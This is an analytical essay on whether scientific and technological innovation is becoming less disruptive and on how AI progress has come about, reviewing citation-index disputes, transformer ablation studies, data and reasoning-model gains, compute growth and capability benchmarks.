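Citations offer another way to look for basic ideas. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 25 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. They used a measure called the CD index. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. If it strengthens earlier work, they tend to cite both. The index is

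CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index lies between −1 and 1. For example, if six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

A very important and surprising discovery can score low on the index, which Park and colleagues calculated five years after each paper was published. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used existing theorems to develop a way to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22, although it also contributed to a Nobel Prize. David Baltimore's 1970 paper scores −0.55, even though it showed that some viruses copy RNA into DNA, which most biologists had not expected.

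The average score fell sharply in every broad field. In the physical sciences it dropped from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, and in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "make" gave way to "improve" and "enhance". But as with the patent classes, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant while the number of others grew.

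The main dispute is about papers that seem to have no references. For such a paper B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found nearly a million papers with a score of exactly 1. A software bug had hidden them in one of the original charts, but they still counted towards the averages. Holst and colleagues then checked a random sample of papers and patents with this score and no recorded references. They found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did cite earlier work, but the databases had missed the references. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes older work look more disruptive. When they removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably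 for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics, Holst and colleagues, had used poor data. Some of it came from a free database in which, according to the reply, a fifth of the entries that could be checked were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Park and colleagues also applied the critics' statistical model, which treats works without references separately, to their own original data and still found that disruptiveness declined by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They compare the decline for papers to the gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131.

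Both sides seem partly right. A drop of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the original drops in the physical and social sciences. For patents, 0.155 is roughly half of the original drop. These comparisons are rough, because the model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, but they suggest that most of the decline measured for papers was not real and that a smaller decline was. The comparison with Nobel winners is also weaker than it sounds, because if prize-winning papers score only 0.09 above average, the index may not be a very good measure of great ideas.

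*Nature* published the critique and a reply in August 2026. The critique now had a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. But VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critique's authors work, still maintains that almost the entire decline disappears after correction.

Longer reference lists create another bias, which Petersen and colleagues described in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024). The more references a paper has, the more likely later authors are to cite one of them for reasons unrelated to that paper. If ten more papers did this in the example above, R would rise from 2 to 12 and the index would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although the idea would be just as new. Park and colleagues tried to adjust for such changes and still found a decline.

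*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), by Jeffrey Macher and colleagues, attributes much of the apparent decline in disruptive patents to gaps in the data and a change in US patent law. For example, the data start in 1976, so early patents are missing many of their citations to older ones and look more disruptive than they were. Macher and colleagues find that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

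*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (2026), an inventory of 105 studies, reports that the evidence consistently points to a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors, and many of the studies use the same index or a similar one, so they may share that index's faults. Studies that use other methods, such as analysing the wording of patents or measuring how often new firms displace old ones, deserve more weight. The evidence on AI is mixed. The inventory includes a study that found a decline in nearly all types of AI patent, while Park and colleagues cite others that found rising disruptiveness in young fields such as AI.

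Together, these studies make it likely that the average paper or patent has become less disruptive, but they don't show that the world produces fewer disruptive ideas each year than it used to.

### Breakthroughs come in waves

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, without using citations. They divided each patent's similarity to those of the next ten years by its similarity to those of the previous five, so a patent scores high if it differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent on an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became very common. A 1990 General Motors patent on an alternating-current ignition system scores lower than Tesla's because it resembles many earlier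 patents as well as many later ones.

Kelly and colleagues counted the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs and divided the number of breakthroughs by the US population. They found three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strongest in plastics and chemicals. The third began in 1985 with computing, genetics and telecommunications, and continued until the data ended.

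Kelly and colleagues' method ranks a list of about 250 historically important patents fairly high on average, but puts pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. A rush of similar patents, as in software, can make early patents in a field look more influential than they were. Because Kelly and colleagues subtracted each year's average score, they could not detect a decline that affected all patents equally. Their results can therefore be true even if Park and colleagues are right about the average.

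The waves show how easy it is to mistake a pause for a permanent decline. Someone who looked at these figures in 1970 would have seen few breakthroughs in the previous 35 years and might have concluded that the great inventions were over, although the computing wave was only 15 years away.

### Decoupled or only delayed?

José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, doubts that anyone can determine whether new technologies are becoming rarer while existing ones improve across technology as a whole, partly because people disagree about which inventions count as fundamental. The studies above suggest that existing technologies have kept improving and that basic ideas have become a smaller share of invention, but there is no good evidence that their number has fallen.

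Nobody has observed what happens to refinement when new basic ideas nearly stop arriving. If refinement doesn't depend on new basic ideas, inventors could continue indefinitely with the ones they already have. If it only lags behind them, progress would continue for a while and then slow down as the good combinations ran out. The two cases would look much the same while basic ideas kept arriving.

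The steady 60 percent rate of new combinations is the best evidence that invention keeps its pace while basic ideas become rarer. But new combinations can be less valuable than earlier ones, and there are some signs that inventors are combining more closely related technologies. Youn and colleagues studied patents with several technology codes. The share whose codes all came from the same class fell from about half before 1930 to around 30 percent after the Second World War, but it has climbed back to about half since 1970.

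Parts may also become less useful as they age. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) includes models in which inventors are less likely to reuse an innovation the older it is. If this happens in reality, a fixed stock of parts would support less and less invention, even if many combinations remained untried.

The electric motor shows how refinement and basic ideas can depend on each other. For more than a century, engineers have put this nineteenth-century invention into new products, including trams, washing machines, disk drives and small drones. But a modern drone also needs lithium batteries and microchips, neither of which existed when the first electric trams ran. Similarly, in Ricón's example of flying cars, inventors had prototypes by 1949, but electric versions had to wait for much better batteries. Improving one part can make an old combination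 practical, and sometimes that part rests on a basic idea from another field.

So refinement probably slows down after basic ideas become rarer, but the delay can last for decades. That could be enough for the thesis, which only requires refinement to continue until AI systems can find new principles themselves. But past delays are not a reliable guide to how many years AI would have. If Weitzman is right that the capacity to test ideas sets the pace, researchers who test a hundred times as many combinations a year will find the good ones much sooner and also run out of them much sooner.

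## Has AI advanced by many small steps or a few large ones?

AI need not follow the pattern of technology in general. If it has advanced mostly through small improvements, it could probably continue for a long time after fundamental new ideas became rarer. A shortage of such ideas would slow it down much sooner if most of its progress came from a few of them.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, mainly about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely. He believed that most innovation in the economy consists of many small improvements by many people, and he expected the same of AI. He also thought a mind needs a vast stock of knowledge more than a clever design, so he defended Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense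 facts into a computer since the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how intelligence works would matter far more than any stock of facts. He pointed out that human brains have much the same structure as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times as large, yet only humans have built cities and rockets.

If Hanson is right, AI should have progressed through many advances, and leaving out any one of them should make little difference. On Yudkowsky's view, a handful of advances should account for most of the progress, which should have come in jumps.

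No single event has settled the question. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself, and within days it could beat the earlier version that had defeated one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had succeeded without learning from human games. Hanson replied that success at one game was weak evidence about general intelligence.

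### A common unit

Researchers compare very different kinds of improvements using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. They choose a target, such as a certain prediction error on a test text, and find how much compute each method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 4.

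Gains from different methods multiply, at least if the methods don't interfere with each other, so a 10-fold gain and a 1.2-fold gain together make a 12-fold gain. Researchers divide the credit using logarithms, because the logarithms of the individual gains add up to the logarithm of the total. The logarithm of 10 is 93 percent of the logarithm of 12, so the 10-fold gain gets 93 percent of the credit.

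*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on the size of algorithmic gains. He said that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and every once in a while about 10x. It takes nearly 13 of the small gains, multiplied together, to match one of the large ones, so his description fits either side of the debate, depending on how often the small gains occur.

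### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used past results to estimate how quickly training methods had improved. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that can be written as

L = A / (N·e^(nt))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of weights, D the amount of training data and t the time in years; A, B, α and β are constants. The terms e^(nt) and e^(dt) represent the assumption that researchers get more out of each weight and each word of data every year. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate n + d. In the version that Ho and colleagues preferred, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), multiplying it by about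 2.7 each year.

Extending Ho and colleagues' estimates over the period 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. They call this a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

Their results seem at first to favour Hanson. They put the gain from the transformer at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is only a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, which leaves four fifths for everything else. Improvement also didn't clearly slow after 2017, though one might expect it to if the transformer had been the one big step.

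But the equation assumes that methods improve smoothly, so the fitted curve would be steady even if progress came in a few large jumps. It also assumes that the gain depends only on the date, not on how much compute a developer uses. Ho and colleagues tried other versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time, and some of these fitted the data almost as well. Their data therefore can't rule out that some methods become more valuable at larger scale. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

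Later estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. An essay for Epoch AI lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with uncertainty ranges that together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author, who worked on some of these estimates, guesses that the gain is about 10-fold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

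MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher number by tracking the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability. But later developers can train on the output of earlier models, and the compute that went into those models usually isn't counted, so catching up can appear to take less compute than it did.

Such high rates are hard to explain with new algorithms. As the Epoch AI essay points out, a gain of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and they don't look different enough to account for that gain.

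### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first ran ablations, in which they trained a small transformer of 3.6 million weights several times, changing one part at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the parts they tested have become standard since 2017.

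| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to tell the network where each word stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the processing units | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling the signals | 1.09 |
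| A different schedule for shrinking the steps during training | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains shrank when Gundlach and colleagues combined them. They compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of recurrent network before the transformer. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. For four parts that developers changed after 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold.

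Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a system are suited to each other. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. If so, adding up the small gains reported in separate papers will overstate the total. This counts against the idea that many small algorithmic changes produced the 22,000-fold gain.

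Gundlach and colleagues used figures from the literature for improvements that they couldn't test well on small models: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways to split text into pieces. Multiplied by the 7.9-fold gain from their experiments, these give a gain of about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

### Gains that grow with scale

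Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million weights for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell with compute, C, as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.089) for transformers with parts similar to those used in 2017.

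Because of this small difference in the exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. It grows about a hundredfold between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023.

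The newer parts, by contrast, hardly changed the exponent (0.093 with them, 0.089 without), so their gain stays nearly the same at any scale.

Correcting the balance between a model's size and its training data also became more valuable with scale. Under the early rule, a hundred times as much compute meant about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much data. The corrected rule increases both about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction helps little in small models but gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute.

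They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, which divides up as follows.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of weights and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain is the product of the 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models and a gain of only about 1.3-fold from the other changes since 2017. Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times as large as this total. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of it, may explain part of the difference.

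On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that a few changes can account for most of the progress, but they did not produce sudden jumps. The transformer, introduced in 2017, had a modest advantage in small models. That advantage grew as developers spent more on compute, so the effect of one idea looked like years of steady improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend more on new architectures than on refinement. That would count against the thesis, since the transformer is the only change here that qualifies as a paradigm idea, and it barely does. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much later progress would have come without it. With the best balance of weights and data for each network, an LSTM in 2023 would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute as an early-style transformer to perform equally well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate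 that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 1,300-fold increase takes about five years. LSTMs would then have matched the transformers of 2023 in about 2028, and the delay would have kept growing by about four months a year.

Five years is probably too optimistic. Developers can't divide an LSTM's training among thousands of processors as easily as a transformer's, and nobody knows whether they could have built an LSTM large enough. They might also have run out of money. The estimate still suggests that lacking a paradigm idea can cause a long and costly delay without stopping progress completely.

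### Progress relative to what?

If an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes the method. These models become about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, or more than 11 times as efficient after five years, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer from the first year to the fifth.

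Both measurements are correct, but the developer had no new ideas in that time. A rapid rise in measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence that researchers keep finding better methods. They may only be applying more compute to one good method, in which case the rise would stop if compute stopped growing.

The 3,360-fold total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from small models. The compute of 2023 is roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the exponents by 25 percent. The total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold when they held the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to more than two million-fold when they let it shift as well. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes made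 up most of the total is more certain than the total itself, because it held in each case.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how best to scale transformers, and few have done the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, as they did for plain gradient descent. It long seemed much worse than newer optimisers for training transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly removed the difference.

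Compute-equivalent gain also misses some useful refinements. FlashAttention reorganises the calculation of attention so that chips move less data, which saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged. Other changes make training more stable. Stability is a convenience when training small models, but very large models can't be trained without it. Some of the transformer's gain at large scale may therefore depend on small changes for which the table shows almost no gain.

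### Better data

None of these experiments tested how much improvements in training data have helped. In September 2026, researchers published an experiment that varied the data and the model recipe separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe, which includes the network's design and training settings. They trained small models with different combinations of text and recipe, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most multiple choice, because prediction errors on different texts are hard to compare.

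Six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain at the largest amount of compute, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, about two thirds of the improvement came from data. Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, but the researchers report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, which is only about 15-fold over six years.

The oldest collection contained web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of. The newest draws on a far larger part of the web, and its makers used a trained program to pick out pages likely to improve a model. People can make this kind of refinement by collecting, filtering and testing data, without changing the network or how it learns.

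The researchers are cautious about their result. Data quality matters a great deal for a small model because its capacity is limited, whereas a large one may benefit more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. They also think better recipes mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. Their recipes begin in 2019, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in architecture, the move to the transformer, which was already standard by then. Different tests or datasets could also have given quite different numbers. One later dataset did worse than the 2019 one, perhaps because it contained many patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, which help little with everyday multiple-choice questions.

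The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. In his view, they have practically the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better because its makers trained it on much more material suited to the tasks that people test. Training on random web pages prepares a model poorly for those tasks. He also notes that two suppliers of training data to AI developers each have revenues of around a billion dollars.

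As the comparison with an exam suggests, a model may improve on the tested tasks without improving as much on others, so gains from data could overstate the improvement in general ability. Much of the data progress in the experiment came from selecting better parts of the same web, which developers can't keep doing forever. The experiment did not test whether text written by AI systems can replace new human text.

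The importance of data supports Hanson's side of the old debate, since he had said that a mind needs a great deal of knowledge. Yudkowsky can reply that a general learning method could absorb that knowledge from text, so nobody had to type it in as the staff of Cyc did. Hanson seems to have been right about the need for knowledge, and Yudkowsky about the learning method.

### Do incremental changes dominate?

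Genewein and colleagues side with Hanson on algorithms, writing that efficiency has improved largely through many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This would strongly support the thesis if it were well founded, but the source they cite is *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for making language models more efficient.

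Ding and colleagues describe many such methods. For example, developers can remove at least half of a model's weights with little loss of performance, store the remaining weights with fewer digits, or train a small model to imitate a large one. But the survey aims to catalogue these methods, not to measure how much of the total gain came from small changes and how much from large ones. The long list shows that researchers have made many improvements, but one of them could still have contributed most of the gain.

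Many of the methods also make a finished model cheaper to store or run. This matters commercially and lets a developer run more copies, but it is separate from how much compute is needed to train a model to a given level.

Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured the contributions of individual changes. Their results suggest that one change of architecture and one correction of a scaling rule contributed the most to progress in pretraining algorithms, contrary to Genewein and colleagues' claim that progress came from many small steps. That claim is more plausible if it includes data, where progress does seem to have come that way. It also fits the period after 2017 better than the period before, although most individual changes to the network since then have contributed surprisingly little.

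In summary, researchers up to 2023 had one large idea, then made it more valuable with more compute, more and better data, and enough technical fixes to keep larger and larger training runs working. This history doesn't fit either side's prediction neatly.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The most important new development since 2023 came from training done after pretraining. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from such models using the trend in ordinary models' test scores as pretraining compute rises. They estimated that GPT-4o, the ordinary model on which o1 was probably based, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of very difficult science questions.

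Across several models and three tests of mathematics and science, the gain from reasoning training was roughly 10-fold, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100. Ho and Berg think this training probably added less than 20 percent to the original training compute. By their estimate, it may have produced a larger gain on these tests than the transformer did. That comparison is shaky because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's gain depends heavily on scale, and they measured it by prediction error instead of test scores.

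The 10-fold figure also excludes the extra computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length as when it answered directly. Ho and Berg compared its scores in both modes with its predecessor's, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the new training and half to the longer answers. This split assumes that the new training was the only difference between the two models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

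Reasoning helped on most of the tests that Epoch AI had data for, and only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. The gains were large in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but small or absent in writing fiction and in guessing where someone took a photograph. Easily checked tasks make up a large share of the tests, so the average gain probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work.

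The reasoning model was a spin-off of existing methods, so it shows that a large step doesn't have to be a paradigm idea. In 2008, Hanson emphasized small steps and Yudkowsky emphasized deep insights, but neither position covered the case in which someone combines familiar parts and gets much more than expected.

Since then, developers have mostly refined reasoning models. They train them with more reinforcement learning, let them work for longer and build more practice tasks. Many of these tasks take place in imitations of real software and websites, where a model can try things out and receive a reward when it succeeds. According to Millidge, some of these imitations are nearly perfect, and experts also write many questions and sample solutions for the training. This is again progress in data, though it costs much more than filtering web pages.

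Nobody has a reliable figure for how much these refinements have added, because companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. The Epoch AI essay notes that AI systems became more capable over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Its author thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose value grows with scale. If he is right, refinement can produce substantial gains even when developers don't make their training runs much larger.

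## Why might improving present AI methods be enough?

The case for improving present methods has three premises. The first is that effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, will keep growing. The second is that AI systems will become more capable as it grows, and the third is that they will pass human level without a new working principle. If all three are true, improving present methods leads to superintelligence, or at least to AI systems that can find any idea still missing.

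### Will effective compute keep growing?

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Every year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms get the same result from a third of the compute. These factors multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. For every copy of an AI system that runs today, developers could then run more copies than there are people.

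Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying the factors compounds the errors. Genewein and colleagues chose a cautious figure for algorithmic progress, but they also cite an estimate of sixfold a year, which would double the total to 22.5. The table shows how the total changes if one or more factors weaken.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
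| All three factors continue | 11.25 | 180,000 | 2.9 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5 | 1,850 | 4.6 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75 | 740 | 5.2 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms gain only 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 | 58 | 8.5 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 | 7.6 | 17 |

If spending stopped growing tomorrow, a thousandfold gain would take less than two years longer than on the full trend. That is encouraging for the thesis, but it assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably aren't. Most of the measured gain from algorithms has depended on scale, so slower growth in compute would probably reduce gains from algorithms too. The fourth row includes a guess at this effect. Hardware gains may also slow, since chip makers have needed more and more research to keep up Moore's law.

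Even slow growth would make today's abilities very cheap. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, AI work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They point out that this would transform much office work even if AI gained no new abilities. But more advanced systems may need far more compute, so the most capable AI could stay expensive.

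### Money, power and chips

Spending will probably be the first factor to slow. If the AI industry spends $400 billion on hardware this year and that amount grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have to spend $39 trillion five years from now, about a third of what the world now produces in a year. Nobody will lend or invest that much unless AI has begun to earn enormous sums, so either spending growth has to slow within a few years or AI has to transform the economy first.

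Growth in AI computing capacity showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. The capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in a single quarter.

This rate is lower relative to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues than it first appears. Computing capacity already reflects both better hardware and higher spending, so its growth should be compared with the product of those two factors, 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75. If physical compute grows only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still gain threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. The largest training runs can grow faster than total capacity for some time, because developers can give them a bigger share of it, but that share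 can't exceed 100 percent.

Electricity is a more local problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for compute at a single data centre had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose the work chips do per unit of energy grows 1.5-fold a year. If both trends held for three more years, the record site's power use would rise about tenfold, from one gigawatt, for example, to the output of roughly ten large nuclear reactors. Developers can divide a training run among several sites, but power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than data centres.

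Doubling the number of chips also doesn't guarantee twice as much useful work. In very large systems, chips may spend more time waiting for data from memory or other chips than calculating. Genewein and colleagues think this could reduce the returns to scaling unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware. Decisions in one country could also slow most of the growth in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

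None of these limits looks likely to stop effective compute from growing this decade, but they could easily slow the growth from tenfold a year to fourfold or less. The developments predicted in the later part of the argument would then take longer to happen.

### Does more compute still bring more capability?

Single tests are a poor guide to long-term progress, because AI systems soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining over three dozen tests, and Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model. Among the models that set records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

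| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicts 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, and Zvi reports in his newsletter issue *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches it.

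This supports the thesis because progress has not slowed and because the faster trend began with reasoning models, which developed from existing methods. It doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough. GPT-4.5, the last record holder without reasoning training, came out two months after o1 and scored five points lower.

The index doesn't show how far away superintelligence is, because no score on it corresponds to the human level, let alone to that of a large organisation of experts. It is also unclear what a steady rise in the index means. Genewein and colleagues observe that progress would be slow if each equal step in capability required multiplying compute, and explosive if capability grew in proportion to compute. The index has risen by equal steps while effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, which looks like the slow case. But the index's makers chose its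 scale, and nobody knows whether a rise from 160 to 170 matters as much in practice as one from 130 to 140, or far more.

If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and 11.25-fold growth a year adds 14 points, then flat spending would reduce the gain to about 9 points a year, and better hardware alone would add about 2. These estimates are rough. Before reasoning models, similar growth in effective compute added just 6 points a year, so a good offshoot of existing methods can considerably change how many points a given increase in compute adds.

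An average also hides uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on software engineering, despite having a lower overall score.

Using more compute also requires more data. If physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year, keeping the best balance of weights and data requires about 1.9 times as much data each year, but the supply of good human-written text doesn't grow that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. AI systems may be able to produce the additional data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, used a search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to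 choose those moves and repeated the cycle. This method works when a search can reliably improve on a first answer, as it can in games and often in mathematics, but it is harder to apply to questions without a clear test.

### Task horizons and real work

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then work out how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

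p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how quickly p falls as t increases. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1 and h is ten hours, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of two and a half hours. Horizons roughly tripled each year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year.

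The tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In METR's January version (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. A few weeks later, METR described even this enlarged collection as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

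This leaves a large gap between the time horizons measured so far and those the thesis requires. A researcher's year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16-hour limit. Horizons would reach that length in about two years if they grew tenfold a year, and in more than four if they grew threefold. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, which is at least 400 million hours. Reaching that would take more than seven years on the faster trend and about fifteen on the slower one. Both estimates assume that a large organisation's hours can be added up as if they were one long task, which is doubtful.

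The more damaging objection is that success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. Naam suspects that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them right or wrong. Four months is a short period, and employees may give AI different kinds of work as it improves, which would distort the trend. But his evidence concerns how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is, so lowering the forecasts by a fixed amount to account for messy work wouldn't answer the objection.

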